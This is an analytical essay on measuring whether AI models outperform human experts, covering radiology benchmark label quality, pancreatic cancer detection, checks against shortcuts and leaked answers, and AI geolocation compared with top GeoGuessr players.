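Weak models compare better with radiologists and stronger models on cases where the labellers disagreed. For medical devices visible on the X-ray, the radiologists matched unanimous labels 98 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 3 matched them 72 per cent of the time. On the split cases, the figures were 67 and 62 per cent, so the gap shrank from 26 points to five. An older model, Gemini 2.5, scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 on the split cases but lower on the unanimous ones.

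Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement and relying most on the cases where agreement is high. This works well for exposing a weak model but is less useful for recognising a superhuman one, because five radiologists can all miss the same faint tumour. A model that finds it is then marked wrong in the group of cases given the most weight.

Changing the panel that labels the images can change a study's conclusion. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without advice from a deliberately imperfect model. When their answers were scored against the labels in the public dataset that supplied the images, accuracy rose from 60.4 per cent without advice to 65.3 per cent with it, a statistically significant gain. A new panel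 of one radiologist and two trainees then judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 per cent, which was not significant.

One possible reason is that the model had learned from the same dataset's labels, so a student who copied a mistake the model had learned from them could be marked correct. But 27 images also give a less precise result than 50, and the new panel's members often disagreed before they discussed the cases. Baltay and colleagues therefore present their panel as a competing standard and do not claim it is better.

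### Labels from reports, and the RSNA benchmark

The cheapest labels come from software that reads the reports radiologists wrote at the time. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated how the software's mistakes affect a test. Of 10,000 imaginary patients, 1,000 have the disease. Suppose a language model labels all 1,000 correctly but also labels 10 per cent of the 9,000 healthy patients as diseased. The test set then contains 1,900 "diseased" patients, 900 of whom are healthy. A perfect image model flags only the 1,000 who have the disease, so its measured sensitivity is 53 per cent. The same error rate matters less when the disease is common. If 3,000 of the patients had it, the perfect model's measured sensitivity would be 81 per cent.

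Labels taken from real reports include both false findings and missed ones. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked 120 images from two large public collections. When they rejected a label of lung cancer, they usually changed it to an infection, fluid around the lung, a partly collapsed lung or no finding. When they rejected "no finding", they most often saw an enlarged heart or fluid.

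The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) tried to improve on labels taken from radiology reports by having a panel check them. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) began with the images and reports from 13,735 chest X-ray examinations. OpenAI's GPT-4o listed the abnormal findings in each report, and a smaller model matched them to 12 labels, such as "lung nodule" and "pleural effusion". The team then sampled 1,000 examinations so that all 12 labels appeared.

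Seventeen chest radiologists reviewed these studies, with three assigned to each. They saw the images and the suggested labels, but not the reports, and chose "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree". In 381 studies, at least two of the three chose "agree all", and only those studies were eligible for the benchmark. The team kept all 123 that had a less common finding, added the 77 others with the most findings, and split the 200 evenly into a public set and a set that RSNA keeps for its own tests.

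In the other 619 studies, most of the reviewers did not fully accept the labels. Some chose "agree mostly", but Wei and colleagues merged that answer with "disagree" because the radiologists had not used the two consistently. The selection rule presumably excluded many studies with faulty labels, but also some hard images on which good radiologists differ. A superhuman model would have the most room to show its advantage on those images.

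Airspace opacity, a whitish area where fluid or other material fills the lung, is the most common finding in the benchmark. The radiologists' agreement with the majority on it had a kappa of only 0.484, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Nine of the 12 findings had a kappa above 0.7.

Two other choices affect what a score means. The radiologists saw a suggested answer before giving their own, which may have drawn them towards it. And every study in the benchmark has at least one abnormality, so the test can't measure how often a model raises a false alarm on a healthy chest.

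The benchmark can still show whether general models find what radiologists agree is there, and a model with a low score has probably missed a lot. But if a model scores 95 per cent, the benchmark alone can't show whether the model or the panel was wrong on the other 5 per cent.

### Race and sex: predictions that experts cannot make

When no expert can draw the conclusion, only an outside fact can confirm the model's answer. In the best-known early cases, that fact was in the patient's records, so nobody had to interpret an image to score the predictions. Poplin and colleagues reported in 2018 that a model could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors did not know how to do this. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues reported that models could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists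 could not do either.

Researchers knew that the predictions were right, but they are still looking for the cues the models used to identify race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that a histogram of grey levels is enough to identify race from a chest X-ray. The histogram counts how many pixels have each brightness and discards all shapes. The paper also cites the patient's position during the X-ray as a major contributor.

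*RadDiff* (2026) looked for differences that a person could put into words. It trained a race classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays, split equally among White, Asian and Black patients, and compared the White and Asian images on which the classifier was most confident. The two groups differed strongly in how often the X-rays counted as normal. *RadDiff* concludes that the predictions depend largely on non-biological confounders, meaning differences in how the groups entered the dataset or how hospitals imaged them.

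That conclusion may not cover every case. According to *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), models can predict race across several types of scan and in patients from outside the original dataset, where the quirks of a single dataset should help less. The same team had earlier predicted race from slides of skin tissue, even after accounting for differences in disease. They traced part of the signal to the epidermis, the skin's outer layer, and suggested that pigmentation was a plausible cue.

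A pathologist could probably learn to look for pigment in the epidermis, but people can't work out a grey-level histogram by eye, because that requires counting pixels. A very simple program can do it. So a cue may be fully identified and easy to check by computer, but still impossible to teach people to see.

### Cancers on scans that radiologists had cleared

Pancreatic cancer matters more to patients, since doctors usually find it too late to cure. In April 2026 a team led from the Mayo Clinic published a study in the journal *Gut* on REDMOD, a specialised model that looks for signs of the disease on CT scans taken before the diagnosis. According to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, the scans came from 219 patients whom radiologists had cleared and who were later diagnosed with the cancer. Of these scans, 87 dated from 3 to 12 months before the diagnosis, 76 from one to two years before,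 and 56 from more than two years before. The comparison group was 1,243 patients who had not developed the disease up to three years later.

*Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection* (Hall, 2026) reports that the team tested REDMOD on 63 of the cancer patients and 430 of the others, after training it on the rest. The model flagged 73.0 per cent of the cancers, a median of 475 days before diagnosis, and cleared 81.1 per cent of the healthy patients. Its AUC was 0.82. Two abdominal radiologists, three years out of their specialist training, flagged 38.9 per cent of the cancers. On scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, the model flagged 68 per cent of the cancers and the radiologists flagged 23 per cent, but there were few such cases.

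The model's higher sensitivity does not show that it reads the scans better than the radiologists. GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* reports that the radiologists had higher specificity in some comparisons, so they may just have set a higher threshold. Suppose they cleared 95 per cent of the healthy patients. On a standard bell-shaped model of the scores, a reader with an AUC of 0.82 would have a sensitivity of only about 36 per cent at that specificity, which is no better than theirs. The 95 per cent figure is invented and the calculation is rough, but it shows that the model's lead could disappear at a matched specificity.

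It is also unclear how many of these cancers were impossible for a human to see. The researchers distinguish missed cancers from "visually occult" ones, in which an expert who looks again still finds no mass. Yet the two radiologists flagged more than a third of the cancers in the test. They may have guessed some of these by luck and caught others from faint signs that a suspicious reader could pick up. The best evidence would be the number of cancers that the model flagged but neither radiologist could see even after learning the diagnosis.

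In further tests on other patients, the model cleared just over 81 per cent of 539 patients from several hospitals and 87.5 per cent of 80 patients in a public dataset. According to BMJ Group, none of these patients had pancreatic cancer, so the tests can confirm the false-alarm rate but do not show how many cancers the model would find elsewhere. The cancer patients were also older than the comparison group, at 69 against 64 on average, even though the researchers matched the groups by age. A later diagnosis confirms that the model's answer was right, but does not show whether the model responded to the cancer or to something else, such as age.

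The group's previous results are a reason for caution. *Personalized Medical Approach in Gastrointestinal Surgical Oncology* gives an AUC of 0.98 for an earlier model by Mukherjee, REDMOD's lead researcher, also on scans from 3 to 36 months before diagnosis. *Challenges of early detection of pancreatic cancer* describes what appears to be the same study, from 2022, in which the model correctly classified 95 per cent of the pre-diagnostic scans and 90 per cent of the control scans. Both models beat two radiologists. But the AUC in the newer study is much lower, at 0.82, so anyone who had planned a screening programme around the earlier figure would have expected far too much.

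The team knows something about the cue REDMOD uses. The model measures 40 features of the pancreas, 90 per cent of which come from versions of the scan filtered to bring out fine patterns in the organ's texture. According to Hall, removing the filtered features lowered the AUC. The researchers interpret the signal as a subtle disturbance of texture spread through the gland. Ajit Goenka, the study's senior author, says in Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer's *Could AI Help Detect the Pancreatic Cancers We Usually Miss?* (2026) that the model uses relationships between features that people "simply cannot perceive with the human eye".

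Goenka may be right, but testing this would take an experiment. Researchers could show radiologists the filtered images alongside the later diagnoses, let them practise, and test them on new patients. If the radiologists improved, at least part of the cue would be teachable. If they didn't, that would support Goenka's view, although it might only mean that the training was poor.

Doctors can't check a flag by looking for a tumour, because the model is meant for patients whose tumours aren't visible. Most flags will also be false. Among 1,000 people with a 3 per cent risk of pancreatic cancer over three years, REDMOD's test results imply that it would flag about 22 of the 30 who have or will develop the disease, and about 183 of the other 970. Only about one flagged person in nine (11 per cent) would have or develop the cancer. Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer estimates that this share is somewhat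 higher, 12 to 15 per cent, when doctors combine the score with other risk factors.

Screening programmes for breast and lung cancer have established imaging tests for borderline results. Goenka told GI & Hepatology News that no such procedure exists yet for pancreases flagged by AI. A negative ultrasound wouldn't prove the model wrong, since the cancer might still be too small to see.

Models that find visible tumours are easier to verify, but they too lack evidence that they benefit patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that PANDA, the model for CT scans without contrast dye, had 99.9 per cent specificity among 20,530 consecutive patients. The review found no study showing that such a model had led to earlier diagnosis or longer survival.

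Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* describes a prospective trial of REDMOD called AI-PACED. The trial is for people whose new diabetes and risk scores suggest a higher chance of pancreatic cancer, and it combines repeated CT scans with stored biological samples. It will measure detection, false alarms and patients' outcomes. Some scans in the original study preceded the diagnosis by about three years, so the researchers may have to follow a flagged patient for that long before they can call the flag a false alarm.

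## Ruling out shortcuts and leaked answers

A model can score well on a fair test with correct answers and still lack the skill that the test is meant to measure. The answer may have leaked, for example because the photograph's file contains its coordinates or because the model saw the same captioned photograph during training. Or the model may use a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer on the test without the skill, such as a mark that only one hospital puts on its X-rays. Each of these checks catches a different failure:

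| Check | Failure it catches | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Strip the metadata, or plant false metadata | The model reads the answer from the file | Copies of the picture in the training data |
| Use unpublished images | The model has seen the picture online | Other people's pictures of the same place |
| Use images from after the training cut-off | The model has seen a copy that the tester doesn't know about | Patterns that the new test shares with older ones |
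| Mirror the images | The model matches the picture to a stored copy | A model may recognise a mirrored copy too |
| Cut off web search and chat history | The model looks the answer up, or knows where the user lives | Facts memorised in training |
| Withhold the image | The model answers from the wording of the question | What the model relies on when it has the image |
| Erase only the evidence | The model answers from the rest of the image | Traces of the evidence or of the editing |
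| Use new hospitals and new photographers | The model recognises the source of the image | Cues that all the sources share |

The training cut-off is the date after which nothing enters a model's training data. It protects a test from leaked answers only if the model also has no web search.

Mirroring a photo reverses any writing and moves the traffic to the other side of the road, and mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side. A model that does worse on mirrored images may therefore have lost legitimate evidence.

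### Patterson's match against o3

In spring 2025, people noticed that OpenAI's o3 could work out where ordinary photographs were taken remarkably well. Some suspected that it was reading GPS coordinates from the EXIF data that cameras store in image files, and inventing visual reasons afterwards. Sam Patterson, a Master-level GeoGuessr player, tested this by playing five rounds against o3 with false coordinates planted in the files. o3 won by 23,179 points to 22,054. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, o3 named the right country every time and twice came within a few hundred metres.

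These guesses can't have come from the metadata, because its coordinates were false. Willison reports that when Patterson reminded o3 to read the tags, its reply gave their location as suburban Bangkok but described the scene as looking like the coffee-growing Andes.

But o3 also had web access, and GeoGuessr's rules forbid outside sources during play. It searched in two of the five rounds. In Austria, it read a taxi firm's web address off a car's rear window and looked up the town. Patterson thought the search in Ireland made less difference. He later replayed both rounds without search, and o3 made nearly the same guesses, so search probably didn't decide the match.

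Web search matters more when a claim is about precise locations. *Where on Earth?* (2025), a test of geolocation at two scales, found that strong closed models identified countries well without search. Search helped with street-level locations, but how much it helped varied between models. Mao and colleagues rule out its influence by using an offline environment.

Patterson's controls did not rule out that o3 had seen some of the places before. The pictures came from Street View, and o3's training data may have included Street View images or the screenshots that players post online. o3 also spent more time on each guess, often over four minutes, while Patterson usually took under two.

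### Piper's beach and Alexander's private photographs

Kelsey Piper, a journalist, gave o3 a picture of a beach under a grey sky. The model correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California, though it explained its answer poorly. Commenters suggested that o3 had used the picture's metadata, Piper's IP address or its memory of earlier conversations.

Scott Alexander designed the test in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, to exclude these explanations. One picture came from Street View, and the rest were his own old photographs, which had never been online. He took a screenshot of each picture, re-saved it in Microsoft Paint to clear the metadata, and mirrored it. Only one of the places was within a thousand miles of his home at the time. He gave o3 Piper's long prompt, with its instructions to list what it sees, consider several regions and look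 for evidence against its leading guess.

| Picture | True location | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless plain (Street View) | Texas–New Mexico border | Right region, about 110 miles off |
| Rocks and the flag of an invented country | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Within 8 km of Gorak Shep |
| Dormitory room | Rohnert Park, California | Columbus, Ohio, as a typical example |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
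| Close-up of brown water | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges (the Mekong came fourth) |
| The house with that lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

The failures are evidence that o3 wasn't relying on leaked locations. If it had been getting them from the files or from Alexander's account, it should have placed the house and the lawn as easily as the Himalayan rocks.

Still, neither Alexander's test nor Patterson's match could have shown that o3 was better than the best players. Alexander chose the pictures, there were only six, and no expert player tried them. Alexander doubted that any human could place the beach or the rocks, but did not test this. Patterson's match had a human opponent, but Alexander tried those images and found them too easy, with place names visible in about half.

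An unpublished photograph can also show a much-photographed place. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, one reader reports testing o3 on ten pictures. It located a Costa Rican resort exactly and a scene in Jerusalem to within a kilometre, but it placed central Illinois in Japan, 10,500 km away. Another reader found that its guesses for Siberian streets were often thousands of kilometres off. The first reader concluded that o3 was best at tourist destinations, and Alexander agreed. The Nepal picture came from a popular trekking route, and in a further test o3 recognised the slopes of Mount Fuji but not Mount Olympus.

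A third reader suggested that o3 hadn't needed to recognise the rocks, because people who plant flags in that part of the world mostly do it near Everest. Alexander replied that o3's written reasoning was about the trail to the base camp, not just Everest. This is some evidence against the reader's theory, but only if the written reasoning was accurate.

Daniel Kang, another commenter, thought that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on tasks like GeoGuessr. Such training would make o3's success weaker evidence about its abilities in general, but it wouldn't be a leak, since human players practise too.

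*Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, by Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues, later tested models on 100 private photographs without metadata, mostly from Europe. Google's Gemini 3 Pro named the exact city or place for 66 per cent and the right country for 93 per cent. This is good evidence that a model can locate photographs it has never seen, but the study had no human baseline. Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists, has also tested models on its own unpublished photos.

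### Radiology questions without the image

Testers usually give a vision-language model a medical image and a question, often with a description of the patient. To find out how much the image contributes, they can ask the same question without it.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 with and without the images on quiz questions from two medical journals, covering radiology and other specialties. Removing the images lowered its accuracy from 80.9 to 67.6 per cent on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions, and only from 86.6 to 82.9 per cent on the *JAMA* questions. A good doctor might also get many of these right from the patient's history, but Gu and colleagues also tested GPT-5 without images on 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without them. It got 37.7 per cent right, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.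 When they replaced all the wrong options with options from unrelated questions, its score without images fell to 20 per cent, which suggests that the original options contained clues.

A model can even outscore radiologists without seeing the X-rays. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, it outscored the leading vision-language models and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10 per cent. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions. It had learned patterns in the wording and answer options of the training questions that also appeared in the test questions.

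Asadi and colleagues also withheld the images from four leading models on six tests, three of them medical. The models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy on average. On three tests, they also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. It did worse than when they left the image out without saying so. A tester who announces the missing image may therefore underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone.

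One remedy is to remove every question that any of the models can answer correctly without the image. This reduced a set of 2,000 medical questions to 514, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 65.5 to 41.1 per cent. The lower figure probably understates GPT-5.1's skill, because the filter also removes questions that a model guessed correctly by chance and keeps only those where the text alone led every model to a wrong answer or none.

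Another test suggests that models can do less with text alone. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A text-only model scored 55.3 per cent, higher than two models that received the X-rays, but one of those two answered "yes" to every question. Answering "no" every time would have scored 52.0 per cent.

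Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced X-rays with ones from other patients that had the opposite correct answer. Four systems used the images, but changed only 48 to 60 per cent of the answers they had previously got right. Two radiologists scored 86 and 82 per cent on a balanced set of 200 cases, and the systems scored 50 to 73 per cent.

On the cases in *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026), GPT-5 was right 32.6 per cent of the time with no images and 47.4 per cent of the time with four-fifths of the images. The gain from adding images is a better measure of a model's skill at reading them than its total score.

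### Erasing only the lesion

Recent models can pass the withheld-image check and still rely on the wrong part of the image. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. When given a plain grey rectangle, all nine asked for a better image and none reported a finding. In Asadi and colleagues' test, models from 2025 confidently described missing pictures more than 60 per cent of the time. Models may have improved, but the tests also differed, because Gurram and colleagues' instructions let models ask for a better image.

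Gurram and colleagues then used editing software to replace the lesion in 219 scans and other medical images with plausible-looking tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image, leaving the lesion intact. The models were right on 83 to 89 per cent of the images that still had the lesion. They still reported the lesion on 41 to 62 per cent of the images from which it had been removed. They reported a finding on 9 to 31 per cent of ordinary images without a lesion.

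Some of the erasures were incomplete. Two specialists who didn't know which images had been edited reviewed 36 erased images and still saw the finding in 16. On the other 20, the nine models reported the finding 43 per cent of the time on average (95 per cent interval, 32 to 56 per cent), so they were probably using something other than the visible lesion, such as the surrounding tissue.

This check becomes harder to interpret as models improve. If a model can detect signs of disease that specialists can't, a specialist's approval of an edited image doesn't prove that the editing removed all of them. Pairs of unedited images from the same patient, with and without the lesion, avoid this problem but are harder to find.

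### How chest X-ray models learned the hospital

Specialised models have long had a related problem. In 2018, Zech and colleagues studied models trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospital systems. The models could identify which system an X-ray came from, and this improved their predictions because pneumonia was much more common in some systems than in others.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose hospital A contributes 1,000 X-rays, 300 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B contributes 1,000, 10 of them with pneumonia. A model ignores the lungs and gives every X-ray from A a high score and every X-ray from B a low one. A random pneumonia case comes from A with probability 300/310, and a random healthy case comes from B with probability 990/1,690. Counting ties as half, the AUC on the combined set is

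(300/310) × (990/1,690) + ½ × [(300/310) × (700/1,690) + (10/310) × (990/1,690)] ≈ 0.78.

Within either hospital the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. A tester can therefore expose this shortcut by reporting each hospital's results separately.

DeGrave and colleagues found a similar failure in 2021 in models for detecting COVID-19. X-rays of patients with and without the disease often came from different sources, so a model could do well by recognising the source, for instance from the text markers on the film. The models did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

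The usual check for shortcuts is to test the model on images from hospitals that supplied no training images. It may score lower there for other reasons, such as harder cases or poorer images, so it helps to run a second model on both sets. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model that was right on 84.9 per cent of lesion images in their main test but only 47.6 per cent in a set from new sources. Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy fell less, from 87.4 to 74.1 per cent. The new images were probably harder, but that alone is unlikely to explain the small model's much larger drop.

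A model can also pass a test at a new hospital by using a cue that most hospitals share. Very ill patients often have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, and these images look different from standard ones. A model that has learned to associate portable X-rays with disease would keep some of its advantage at almost any hospital.

### Photographers as a geolocation shortcut

Geolocation models can similarly recognise the photographer. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked five public tests. In four of them, 56 to 98 per cent of the test images came from photographers who also had images in the data that models train on or search. The highest figure was for OpenStreetView-5M, even though its designers kept every test image at least a kilometre from any training image.

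Jiang and colleagues divided that dataset again so that no photographer appeared in both the training and test sets. As a control, they made a training set of the same size by removing images at random. Separating the photographers lowered three specialised methods' accuracy at identifying the country by 27 to 39 percentage points compared with the control. Removing images at random changed it by little more than one point.

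The change reversed the ranking. On a sample of 5,000 images, the specialised model PLONK fell from 73.6 to 46.9 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did not use the dataset's training images, scored 66.4 per cent and moved from fourth place to first. But Jiang and colleagues could remove photographers only from data they controlled. Gemini may have been trained on some of the same public photographs, and this experiment can't show whether it was.

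### When a camera artefact is part of the skill

The "meta" clues that GeoGuessr players use, such as the tape on the Street View car in Ghana, are harder to classify. Patterson told Willison (2025) that the software that joined the photographs left large rifts in the sky in Senegal, Montenegro and Albania. These rifts have nothing to do with the countries themselves, much like a hospital's text marker in the case of pneumonia.

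A cue is part of the skill, rather than a shortcut, if it will also be present, and still point to the right answer, in the images that the claim is about. If the claim is that a model beats champions at GeoGuessr, both sides may use the rifts visible in the sky of some Street View images. If the claim is that the model can locate photographs from people's phones, both the model and the human experts should be tested on phone photographs.

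By the same rule, recognising the photographer is a shortcut in a test of how well a model locates photographs taken by strangers, but a real ability if an investigator or stalker already has a person's earlier photographs and wants to locate a new one.

For radiology, the rule should also require that the cue give the user information they don't already have. A link between portable X-rays and illness may hold at other hospitals too, but the doctor who ordered the X-ray already knows that the patient was too ill to get out of bed. To support a claim that a model reads X-rays better than radiologists, the tester should compare the model and the radiologists separately on portable X-rays and on other X-rays.

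Some cues also stop working. Google may photograph Senegal again without the rifts, and a hospital may replace its scanners. Serious players follow Street View updates for this reason. A claim that depends on such a cue needs a new test whenever the images change.

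## Geolocation: have models passed the best players?

The best live-play evidence that a model can beat expert geolocators dates from 2023. PIGEON, the specialised model that sorts Street View scenes into 2,203 cells, played 458 duels on GeoGuessr and outperformed players at every level, including the Champion Division. It also won all six games against Trevor Rainbolt, a leading professional. Later studies have tested much more general models, but mostly with weaker human comparisons, and their results seem to conflict on whether models or humans are ahead.

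### PIGEON's 458 duels

A model that learns to sort pictures into categories usually treats every wrong category as equally wrong. On a map this wastes information, because a guess in the next cell is much better than a guess on another continent. Haas and colleagues therefore gave PIGEON partial credit for nearby cells during training. If a cell's centre is x km farther from the true place than the centre of the correct cell, it gets a weight of

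exp(−x / 75),

which is 0.37 at 75 km and 0.02 at 300 km. In an early version of the model, this change cut the mean error from 990 to 877 km. Haas and colleagues also drew the cells along administrative borders, where road markings and signs often change, and the median error fell from 60.6 to 55.5 km.

The number of views mattered more. The median error was 131 km with one picture of each place and 61 km with four pictures covering all 360 degrees. The finished model had a median error of 44 km on 5,000 Street View locations it had not trained on, and it named the right country for 92 per cent of them.

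In the duels, a browser program took four screenshots of each scene and submitted PIGEON's guess. The opponents didn't know they were playing a model. They could move along the road, but PIGEON could not. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives the human players' median errors in these duels as 151 km for the Champion Division, 174 km for Master and 1,714 km for Gold.

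These errors partly reflect the rules of the game. Rounds get harder as a duel goes on, and strong players probably lasted longer, so they faced more hard rounds. That may be why the Champions' median error is only 23 km lower than the Masters'. The time limit may also have increased the players' errors, because an opponent could have as little as 15 seconds left once PIGEON had guessed.

If PIGEON and Rainbolt had been equally good, PIGEON would have had a one in 64 chance of winning all six games, so it was very likely the better player under those conditions. Memory doesn't explain the results, because only 1.8 per cent of the duel locations were within 100 metres of a place in PIGEON's training data, and top players have also seen many Street View locations before. PIGEON's record is good evidence that a model had passed Champion Division players at timed duels by 2023. It is weaker evidence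 about the world's very best players, because Rainbolt was only one player and may not have been among them.

### Anthropic's 6,000 photographs

In September 2026 Anthropic published a test in which several models estimated where 6,000 Flickr photographs were taken. The models had no metadata and could not use image search or other tools. Anthropic had removed pictures that are impossible to place, such as extreme close-ups, and had sampled the rest by continent. Its Mythos Preview model had a median error of 37.0 km and placed 23.7 per cent of the photographs within 1 km. The median error was 47.2 km for Mythos 5 and 181 km for Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Anthropic concluded that the best language models are "now approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos".

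No human tried to locate these photographs. Anthropic acknowledged this and used the medians from PIGEON's duels as a proxy. By that comparison, both Mythos models beat the Champion Division and Opus 5 roughly matches the Master Division.

It is hard to say whether the proxy favors the models or the players. The players saw a panorama and could move around in it, while the models saw a single frame. PIGEON's error more than doubled when it had one view instead of four, so people would probably also do worse with one frame. But the players also had a time limit, their rounds got steadily harder, and they were often guessing from roads less distinctive than the places people photograph for Flickr.

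The same model's median error can vary several-fold between sets of photographs. Haas and colleagues trained a sister model, PIGEOTTO, on Flickr and Wikipedia photographs and tested it on five sets of images. Its median error was 70.5 km on a small set of landmarks, 333 and 383 km on two more varied Flickr sets, and 415 km on a set of Street View scenes, nearly six times the landmark figure. The Champions' median of 151 km is only about four times Mythos Preview's 37 km, so the proxy can't show whether Champions would have beaten 37 km on Anthropic's photographs.

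Leaked answers are a smaller worry. The Flickr collection has been public for years, but Anthropic also tested the models on pictures from after their training cut-off and found a similar spread of errors, so the models probably hadn't memorised the individual pictures. They might still have learned from older pictures by the same photographers, a shortcut that Jiang and colleagues found in other geolocation tests.

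### The championship rounds

GeoGuesser Bench, which Mao and colleagues published in November 2026, compares models with people on the same locations. It includes 42 rounds from the grand finals of the 2023 and 2024 world championships. The better of the two finalists' guesses averaged 4,770 points. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the 23 models, averaged 4,352.

This result also shows how unreliable the proxy is. The finalists beat Opus 4.8 by 418 points a round on the same locations. But Opus 4.8's median score was 4,923 points, which corresponds to an error of about 23 km, and comparing that with 151 km, as Anthropic did with its own medians, would suggest that it is far better than a Champion. This is partly because Opus 4.8's worst rounds lower its average score but hardly affect its median. The finalists' guesses were also much better than the proxy suggests. They averaged 4,770 points,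 so their median error can't have been more than about 144 km, even if half the guesses had been perfect, and it was probably far lower.

Many of the models' low scores come from rounds they never answered. Across all 23 models, 46 per cent of attempts at championship rounds scored zero. In most of these, the model either used up its 40 steps without answering or gave the location as unknown. Opus 4.8 failed to answer only two rounds, and leaving those out raises its average to 4,570, which closes about half of the gap.

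Claude Fable 5 is a more extreme case. It left 18 of the 42 rounds unanswered, mostly because it ran out of steps, and averaged 4,937 points on the other 24. That is well above the finalists' 4,770, but their figure covers all 42 rounds. Suppose the 18 unanswered rounds were somewhat harder and the finalists averaged 4,548 on them. Their average on the other 24 would then be

(42 × 4,770.3 − 18 × 4,548) / 24 ≈ 4,937,

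exactly the same as Fable 5's. A modest difference in difficulty could therefore account for the model's whole lead. The only fair comparison is with the finalists' guesses in those 24 rounds.

Opus 4.8 did best when Mao and colleagues stopped it from moving along the road. It then averaged 4,646 points, 124 below the finalists' 4,770. That gap could easily be chance, since the model's average in the main run had a standard error of 128. Taking the better of two guesses could also have raised the finalists' figure by more than 124 points. Opus 4.8 may therefore have been as good as a typical finalist on this run. However, this was the best of six runs with different settings, and the model scored below 4,770 in all six.

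The championship rounds had been broadcast, so the models might have seen the answers in training. Mao and colleagues found no sign of this. Nineteen of the 23 models scored higher on 80 other locations that had never appeared in a public competition.

Mao and colleagues classified the failures of four weaker models and found navigation errors, such as inefficient routes or losing track of places already explored, in 78 per cent of the failed championship rounds. Misreading the scene contributed to 14 per cent. A low score on this test may therefore reflect how a model uses its steps more than how well it recognises places.

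### Naming the right country

Talreja and colleagues measured how often experts and models named the right country in Street View scenes. Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion, was right 97.3 per cent of the time. The other two experts, both Champion Division players, scored 96.7 and 90.0 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model at 91.2 per cent, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 90.4 and GPT-5 at 88.4. Two models beat one of the three experts, but every model was at least 5.5 percentage points behind the other two. Georgia Tech (2026), where the study was done, reported the results as 90 per cent for the best model and 96 per cent for the team of experts.

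The percentages suggest that each expert's score comes from the 150 scenes that all three experts shared, while each model's comes from all 500. If so, the champion, Casapu, led Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 6 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.5 to 10. That is fairly clear evidence that Casapu was better, unless the shared scenes were easier. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the weakest of the three experts is too small to show which was better.

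The conditions may have favoured the experts slightly. The experts sometimes used the game's compass, which the models didn't have, and the models all got the same prompt, whether or not it suited them. Country accuracy is also a coarse measure. A guess of Vladivostok for a street in Moscow counts as correct, although it is more than 6,000 km off.

PIGEON's accuracy on its own test was 92 per cent, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's here, yet it beat Champion Division players in duels. The locations differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Time pressure is also a likely reason for the different outcomes, because Talreja and colleagues' experts were writing out their evidence for each scene, which is much slower than playing a duel.

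### Tests on unpublished photographs

The investigative journalists at Bellingcat responded to Anthropic's claim with their own test. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, gave each model 52 photographs that had never been online and asked for one set of coordinates for each. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photographs within 25 km of where they were taken, and several models placed at least ten within 1 km.

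These medians, from pictures that can't have been in any model's training data, are lower than the one Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview. This strengthens the case that the models' skill is real, but doesn't show that it is superhuman, because the test ranked the models against one another.

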